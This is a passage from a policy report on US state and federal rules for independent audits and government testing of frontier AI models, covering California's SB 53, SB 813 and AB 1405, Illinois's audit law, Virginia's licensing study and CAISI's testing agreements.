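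The version of SB 53 that reached the committee in July 2025 did not require an audit, but its disclosure rules on outside testing were much stronger than those that became law. A developer would have had to publish the results of assessments by third parties it contracted with. It would also have had to disclose how much access the testers had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits it placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and government officials. Readers could then have distinguished a month of testing on a model without safeguards from an afternoon with the public version. The enacted law requires only a summary of the extent of third-party involvement, so a developer could describe both in similar words.

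The July bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organisations working on catastrophic risk from warning the attorney general. The final act has no such clause for outside organisations, and its whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator who found that a developer had misdescribed its tests might therefore have to consider a confidentiality agreement before reporting it.

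The committee then added a requirement for compliance audits, which would not have tested the models themselves, with the agreement of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. From 1 January 2030, each large developer would have had to retain an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and on any passages of the protocol that were too unclear to check. The audit team would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of these models, with access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the attorney general would have received a high-level summary.

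The audit requirement disappeared during the summer. Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025 rewrote the bill, and the digest in a later legislative analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audit. Legislators also weakened other parts of the bill between July and September, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They therefore probably dropped the audit as part of a general compromise with the bill's opponents, and partly because of doubts about whether enough competent auditors existed.

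New York legislators probably removed the RAISE Act's audit requirement before the bill reached Hochul. In July 2025 the Californian committee wrote that the act required independent audits, and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. But the committee's citation links to print A of the bill, and the 2026 amendments revise print B, according to the New York State Senate's text. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of what Hochul's amendments removed includes a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but doesn't mention an audit. Even if the requirement had reached Hochul, her insistence on matching California would have put it at risk.

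### Whether disclosure is enough without verification

Under either law, an attorney general can easily see that a developer has published no framework, or that its transparency report omits the line on third parties. An evaluator might publicly contradict a company's account. Subtler failures would be much harder to find. For example, a company could give its evaluators a model that refused most of their questions, then truthfully report that an outside organisation had found no dangerous capabilities. Nobody reading the report could tell that the test was nearly worthless. SB 53 also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Californian employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents, but a law that depends on whistleblowers will mostly catch flagrant breaches.

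The committee made a similar argument for its audit, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which argued that even honest disclosure has limits because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own technology. Outsiders are more numerous and more varied than a company's staff, and may notice risks that the staff missed. An auditor who only checks compliance would not find such risks, because finding them requires testing the model.

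Opponents of mandatory testing reply that the methods are not ready. Respondents to the working group's draft pointed to an immature field of evaluators, missing standards, weak measurement science and difficulty getting access to models. A legislature that required a particular test could write a poor one into law, and companies would then train their models to pass it. A good result might also reassure people more than it should.

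This is a convincing reason not to write specific model evaluations into a statute, but a much weaker argument against the audit that California dropped. An auditor can use records and interviews to check whether a company ran the tests it promised and gave evaluators the access it described. Neither check requires agreement on how to measure a model's skill at designing pathogens. Vague frameworks would limit such an audit, which is presumably why the committee wanted auditors to report passages they could not check.

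The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem for both kinds of work. The committee responded by announcing the duty more than four years ahead, to give firms time to hire and train people for a market they knew was coming. Without a duty, few companies will pay for audits, and few auditors will gain experience. Illinois has since adopted a compulsory audit with a shorter delay. California has instead begun with the auditors, through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Gluck told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and that the laws were only a first step.

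### SB 813 and the abandoned legal shield

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in February 2025 as a much more ambitious bill. It would have had private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs) certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), certification would have created a legal presumption that could protect developers from civil liability for their certified models.

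The shield would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for inspection, but it would have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to sue. They would have started with a presumption against them, and the developer would have held most of the evidence they needed to overcome it. The scheme could also have corrupted the certifiers, because if several MROs competed for developers' fees, the most lenient would have attracted business, and their certificates would still have carried legal protection. Current testing methods are weak, which makes this worse, since a certificate could have protected a company even after researchers had shown that the test behind it did not work.

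The bill changed several times. By January 2026, it would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission and replaced the MROs with "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An organisation called Fathom sponsored the bill. A later version, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have had the commission write one set of standards for compliance with Californian law and another for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The final bill dropped the commission and both sets of standards. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

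The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups to advise on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what an auditor can check in practice, but they will also help choose the standards for people who may later inspect their employers.

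An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must explain which benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. They must have no "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess. The European code defines independence in almost the same words but also rules out financial dependence. Under California's separate rules on money, an IVO may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and it must ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment. An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer might still qualify if it could show that its judgment was unaffected.

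Audits by IVOs are voluntary, and the act expressly does not require one before a company develops or deploys a model. It also sets no date for designating the first IVO. All that remains of the legal shield is a clause that makes an audit under the act's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that it was too narrow or badly done. Reducing the shield to this clause removes most of the objection to the original bill, but it also removes most of a company's incentive to volunteer for an audit.

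### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AB 1405 and SB 813 both define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the ban too broadly, as applying to any AI audit.

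An evaluator who only measures how well a model can write malware would probably not need to register, because this does not assess a company's controls. It is less clear whether evaluators who test safeguards would need to. If a developer promises in its framework that filters will block requests for help with biological weapons, the filters are arguably a system it needs for compliance with state law, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework. An organisation that the developer hired to attack those filters might then be conducting a covered audit, even if it thought of its work as research. The agency would do well to use its power to adopt regulations to settle this before 2029, since a small research group could easily break the rule by accident.

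An earlier version of the bill would have avoided this problem because it covered only audits that a state statute required, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* shows. But no California statute requires an audit of frontier models, so the register would not have covered audits of those models. The final wording also covers a developer that voluntarily pays someone to check its compliance with SB 53.

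Registration involves no examination. An auditor must supply its business details, the laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds, and an account of its standards and the basis for its claims of accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Most of the law's force comes from its rules of conduct:

- An auditor may not check its own work or have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
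- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking one for 12 months after the audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit of subject matter for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
- The audit report must state its limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor received.

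The last rule would expose some of the weak testing that SB 53's transparency reports can conceal. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, and does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

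The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as "premature". According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, its representative argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to questionable audits and distrust. The later start date partly addresses this objection, because SB 813's criteria for IVOs should exist a year before the register opens. But an auditor can register without meeting those criteria. If the working groups fail to agree on useful standards, Californians could have a list of auditors but little way to judge their quality.

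### Virginia's study of licensing

Virginia is considering whether to license independent AI auditors, a stricter approach. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports third-party audits. A new or existing state agency would issue the licences. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

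A licence would normally require auditors to prove their competence before they start work, whereas California's register relies largely on removing bad auditors afterwards. Licensing gives clients more assurance, but it needs an agreed test of competence, and the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about missing standards would apply more strongly to it. A demanding test could exclude some of the few people who now have relevant experience. The commission will also have to decide which work needs a licence. If it copies California's definition of an audit, Virginia could license people who check a developer's compliance but not those who test the developer's models.

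## Illinois and the annual independent audit

Illinois is the first US state to make large AI developers hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315, now Public Act 104-0538) on 6 July 2026. Legislators took most of it from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then added an annual audit that starts in 2028. An independent auditor will check whether each large developer has complied with the act's main section, which includes following its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework, chooses the auditor and redacts the report before the state receives it.

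### Who needs an auditor, and from when

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit only of large developers. It uses the same thresholds as California and New York, which are more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. For example, a company that already has a large enough model and first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

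The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duty to publish a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost no conduct to examine. The first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The audit is due every year, whether or not the developer releases a model, so a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use still needs an auditor. Under the EU's code, a company must find an outside evaluator only when it prepares to put a model on the market.

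### Choosing the auditor

Section 10(d), the audit clause, requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* summarises this as "demonstrated frontier-model safety expertise", but the act's wording is looser, because an accounting firm could point to specialists it hired for earlier work. The act does not expressly require such specialists to join the audit team, although a firm without any would struggle to show that it was competent.

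Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The act does not limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer, or require developers to change auditors after a certain number of years. So an auditor could still earn most of its income from one developer and know that it might lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The EU's code would probably treat such an auditor as financially dependent.

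Nobody licenses or approves the auditors, and few organisations have all the skills the audit requires. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) points out that accounting firms know how to check a company against stated controls but lack experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators know the models but lack experience with such checks. Malackowski and Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so have a stake in this market, add that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, which they believe the act forbids. Their reading seems too strict, since a research partnership is not obviously a financial interest and the act allows ordinary fees.

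Self-review may be the bigger difficulty. An evaluator could test a model and later audit whether the developer had described that test honestly. California's AB 1405 will stop auditors from checking their own work, but Illinois requires only that the audit report disclose conflicts of interest.

### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The auditor can therefore compare a full document with its public version and judge whether each redaction was necessary. The act gives no one else outside the company the right to make that comparison.

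The developer may impose security measures to protect national security, public safety, its cybersecurity, or its trade secrets and other confidential business information. It may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor from keeping or removing material, and require confidentiality.

Such measures make sense for a test that describes how to culture a pathogen, but applying them to everything would make a careful audit very difficult. Auditors need a record of the evidence behind each conclusion so that colleagues can check it and they can defend it later. They would have no such record if they had to read hundreds of pages of test records in a locked room and leave without notes. The act does not limit how strict the measures can be or name anyone to settle disputes. An auditor's best protection is to negotiate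 these terms before accepting the job, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to put them in the contract well in advance. The contract should also cover interviews with staff, since the act mentions only "materials".

### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. A description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10.
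2. Any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale for each, and any recommendations for improvement.
3. A detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to be responsible and given them enough power.
4. A list of the people who worked on the audit.
5. The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have.
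6. The audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed.
7. The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its policies. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define the term. The auditor's assessment of these controls may be the most useful part of the report, because it can show that a written policy is not being followed. If a framework lets a safety officer delay a launch, for example, the auditor can check whether the officer received the test results in time to use that power.

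The account of methods should help readers spot a superficial audit, such as one based on two days of reading rather than on interviews and original test logs.

### What the audit covers

The act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, so the audit does not cover some of the developer's other duties. Several law firms nonetheless describe it as a check on compliance with the whole act.

| Duty of a large developer | In force from | Does the audit cover it? |
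|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
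| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 | Only where the framework's own procedures for incidents are concerned |
| Protect employees who report dangers, and give them an anonymous internal channel | 1 January 2027 | No |
| File an annual statement of ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the state's costs | 1 January 2027 | No |

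The audit focuses on the framework, and the developer decides how much to promise in it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes one existing commitment: "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer cannot break that promise, so an auditor cannot find a violation. The act requires the framework to address ten subjects, and an auditor should report any that are missing, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

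The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether its safeguards would stop an attacker. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could lead readers to expect both. Another law firm, Akerman, calls the bill "intentionally modest", which is closer to the text.

The ban on false statements could still lead the auditor to examine the model's actual risks. If a developer announced that its model could not meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10 would have reason to ask for the internal test results. If those results contradicted the announcement, the auditor could report a violation without testing the model. The auditor could not do so if the developer had run only weak tests and honestly believed the results, since the act excuses reasonable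 statements made in good faith.

### "Substantially complied" and the choice of auditing standard

The act does not define "substantially complied", so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for biological risks before every release, and the developer ran it before nine releases out of ten but skipped it for its most capable model yet. One auditor could find substantial compliance because the developer ran most of the tests, while another could disagree because it missed the most important one.

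The report must describe material deviations whatever the verdict, so readers will usually learn more from the deviations than from the verdict. A favourable verdict does not protect the developer from a penalty, because the attorney general can sue over any failure to comply with the framework. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is also a problem because in American accounting it usually refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which are a poor fit for AI safety. The attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, are a better candidate. Accountants use them to examine claims about other subjects, including the security controls covered by SOC 2 reports. Accountants also have experience in checking unfamiliar kinds of information. Among S&P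 500 companies that reported on sustainability in 2023, 73 per cent obtained outside assurance for at least part of what they reported, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* that the AICPA is now revising these standards, partly to cover such emerging areas.

Auditors who adopted the attestation standards would still have to choose between two levels of work. In an examination, an accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance. In a review, the accountant does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The act does not specify a level, though its requirement for a "detailed assessment" and certified results suggests an examination.

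Attestation also requires criteria precise enough for different accountants to reach similar conclusions, so a conscientious auditor might decline to give an opinion on the vaguest parts of a framework. California's abandoned audit requirement would have made auditors identify passages too unclear to check, and Illinois would have done well to copy that rule.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, argues in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit duty is impossible to meet because nobody has written auditing standards for frontier model safety. NetChoice is right that standards are lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with outside assessors as nascent. But much of the audit, like the one California dropped, consists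 of checking records of what the company did. The objection is stronger where the auditor must judge technical matters, such as whether a claim about catastrophic risk was materially false.

The NYU Stern Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act, issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This would be an easy way to reduce the uncertainty before 2028, though the act does not require it.

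### Who reads the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy on its website, along with a broad summary of the auditor's findings. It must also send a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

The developer may redact on the same grounds as in California and New York, such as trade secrets and national security, and must likewise explain its redactions in the published version. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

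No state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the audit report, as DLA Piper correctly points out. Some summaries make the state's access sound broader. The law firm Cooley, for example, writes that the developer must publish a redacted report and "provide the audit report" to the agency and the attorney general, which sounds as if officials get the full version.

The act's public-records clause may add to the confusion. It exempts from records requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report that the agency or the attorney general holds, along with any of the auditor's working papers in their possession. The state might have a full copy because a developer volunteered it or because the attorney general obtained it in an investigation. But the clause does not require developers to give the state anything.

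An auditor might find that a developer never fixed a serious weakness in the protection of its model weights, although it had promised a fix in its framework. The developer should keep the technical details off its website, where they would help thieves. Officials could receive them safely, because the exemption would keep them confidential. But the developer can also remove them from the state's copy, so the people who decide whether to sue may not learn how serious the weakness is. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from telling them, and the act's whistleblower rules, like California's, do not separately protect outside auditors.

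The one remaining check on excessive redaction is the next year's auditor, who can read the previous report in full and say whether the developer removed more than the law allows. By then, the public and the state will have relied on the redacted version for about a year.

### How the bill changed and who supported it

The act went through the legislature quickly. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 11 May, replacing the entire text of an existing bill. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said in committee two days later that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Curran was right about that draft, which required only that audits follow "best practices". A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*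 (2026), filed on 19 May, introduced the audit rules that became law.

| | Draft of 11 May | Draft of 19 May and final act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the audit duty | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None specified | Demonstrated competence |
| Financial rules | None | No financial interests, and no pay that depends on the result |
| Limits on the auditor's access | No security measures specified | The developer may impose security measures |
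| Failings the report must include | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Redactions when the state asks for the report | Only those that federal law requires | Any that the act allows in public documents |
| Public summary of findings | Not required | Required, with a 30-day deadline for the summary and report |

The changes improved the rules on auditors but gave the state less information. The added year and the rules on competence answered reasonable complaints. The retreat on redaction is harder to justify, because the same draft added the public-records exemption for unredacted reports, which would have reduced much of the risk of giving officials a full copy. Schweikert attributes the amendments to requests from the emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, but does not say who asked for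 which change.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it unanimously, according to the television station WAND. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that OpenAI had endorsed building a national standard from matching state laws, which it calls "reverse federalism". Daniel Didech, who presented the bill in the House, told Capitol News Illinois that legislators kept the audit because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

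Most of the organised opposition came from trade groups. Schweikert quotes Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, who called the audit an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The revenue threshold addresses most of this complaint, since few start-ups earn $500 million a year. Kudon also objected that Illinois was departing from the template the three states were supposed to share. He was right, because a developer that complies in California will have to do something new in Illinois.

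### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer can face these penalties if it fails to have an audit done, publish or send a required document, report an incident properly, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Private individuals cannot sue under the act.

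For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is 0.03 per cent of that revenue. Such a company could afford to refuse an audit every year, but the public would be able to see that it had refused. The emergency management agency must publish a list of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, so outsiders can check which of them have published an audit. A developer that does not file a statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

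An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, and the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The act also sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

### When a federal rule can replace the act

Under Section 17, a developer can comply with the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the agency has designated. The federal document must meet three main conditions:

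- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter.
- It must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.
- It must require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

A developer that chooses this route must declare it to the agency. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates the Illinois act.

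Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent of the audit condition. Illinois seems to have needed one because of a change between drafts. In the 11 May version, a federal rule could replace only the section on incident reporting, so the audit would have continued. The next draft let a federal rule replace the whole act, which could have ended the audit if the new condition had not been added.

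A federal document can replace the Illinois act only if it requires independent audits. Latham & Watkins note that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review could not replace the act unless the federal government added this requirement.

The audit condition is also worded differently from Illinois's audit requirement. A federal audit must cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", but the Illinois audit does not directly cover the duty to report incidents. If Congress copied Section 10(d) word for word, the agency would have to decide whether the result met the state's own test.

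## Testing by the US government and the unpublished federal framework

No federal law requires developers to let outsiders test their frontier models, but CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, tests many of them by agreement. Since June 2026, an executive order has also invited developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Both schemes are voluntary. The public knows little about the terms of CAISI's agreements, and the White House has not published its rules for early access.

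### CAISI's agreements with developers

The first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI was then the US AI Safety Institute, and became CAISI in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI, but most documents about its testing use the name CAISI.

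On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the renegotiated agreements updated "MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which are usually less binding than contracts.

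The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The EU's code also requires companies to consider loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A developer that relied on CAISI alone might therefore have no outside check on either of those risks.

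NIST's announcement omits most of the information needed to judge the tests, including how long evaluators have access, whether they can examine a model's internals, and whether a developer can block publication. The word "frequently" in the announcement also suggests that developers sometimes supply only the ordinary version, with its refusals intact. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce secretary why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its agreements.

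### What CAISI publishes

CAISI can be very open about a test. *NIST's CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026)* reports a Chinese model's scores on nine benchmarks in five fields, along with the limits on computing effort and the method for combining the results. The method gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from which tasks the models solved. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when θ equals δ.

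On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would, on this scale, solve it more than 90 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, while by DeepSeek's own figures it was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used unpublished tasks that DeepSeek could not easily have trained on. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

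In July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One benchmark used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable models. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. The text of their findings does not name the leading models.

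CAISI discloses much less about American models than about Chinese ones. Its predecessor published a joint pre-deployment evaluation with the British institute, but the individual model evaluations in NIST's list of updates since then appear to cover only Chinese models. The public has therefore seen a small and unrepresentative share of CAISI's work.

Political pressure may be part of the reason. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports, though it would continue to evaluate models internally. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings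 help other researchers.

CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models since then, so any ban was partial or temporary. A more ordinary explanation for the gap is confidentiality. CAISI can test a publicly available Chinese model without the developer's help, but it needs an American developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the developer will usually want the work kept confidential in return.

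### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order gave three bodies 60 days to set up a second route for government testing. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had to consult NIST's director, among others, but the order does not mention CAISI. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the process:

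1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
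4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe it instead as a review before public release.

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), that version fell through two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) adds that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations, while 14 contain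 10. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer less.

Unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws and the EU's Act, this threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can cover an efficient model trained with relatively little compute. But because the test is secret, a developer can learn whether its model passes only from the government. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would fall below the threshold. CAISI might still test such a model under its own agreement.

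The order does not require the government to write a report, tell the public that a review took place, or give the developer a verdict. It also does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger.

### Whether the review is voluntary

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement but does not affect their powers under other laws. Defense One reads the clause as forbidding agencies to impose such requirements, which is broader than its wording.

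Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those powers when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved.

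The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the worry extends beyond the left. When the order came out, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed its rejection of licensing but warned of "a de facto gatekeeping regime that favors incumbents" in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

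Both episodes took place before the agencies had finished the framework, so they reveal more about the government's leverage than about how reviews now work. Even so, a developer that had seen Anthropic temporarily lose its products would hesitate to refuse a request for access. Developers also face milder pressure. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise them that the order contains no penalties for staying out, but that staying out may hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

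### A framework only participants can read

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with a group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, President Trump had signed a separate accord with leading AI companies.

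Parts of the framework have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. This makes the government more likely to test what customers will use, but leaves developers less time to fix any problems it finds.

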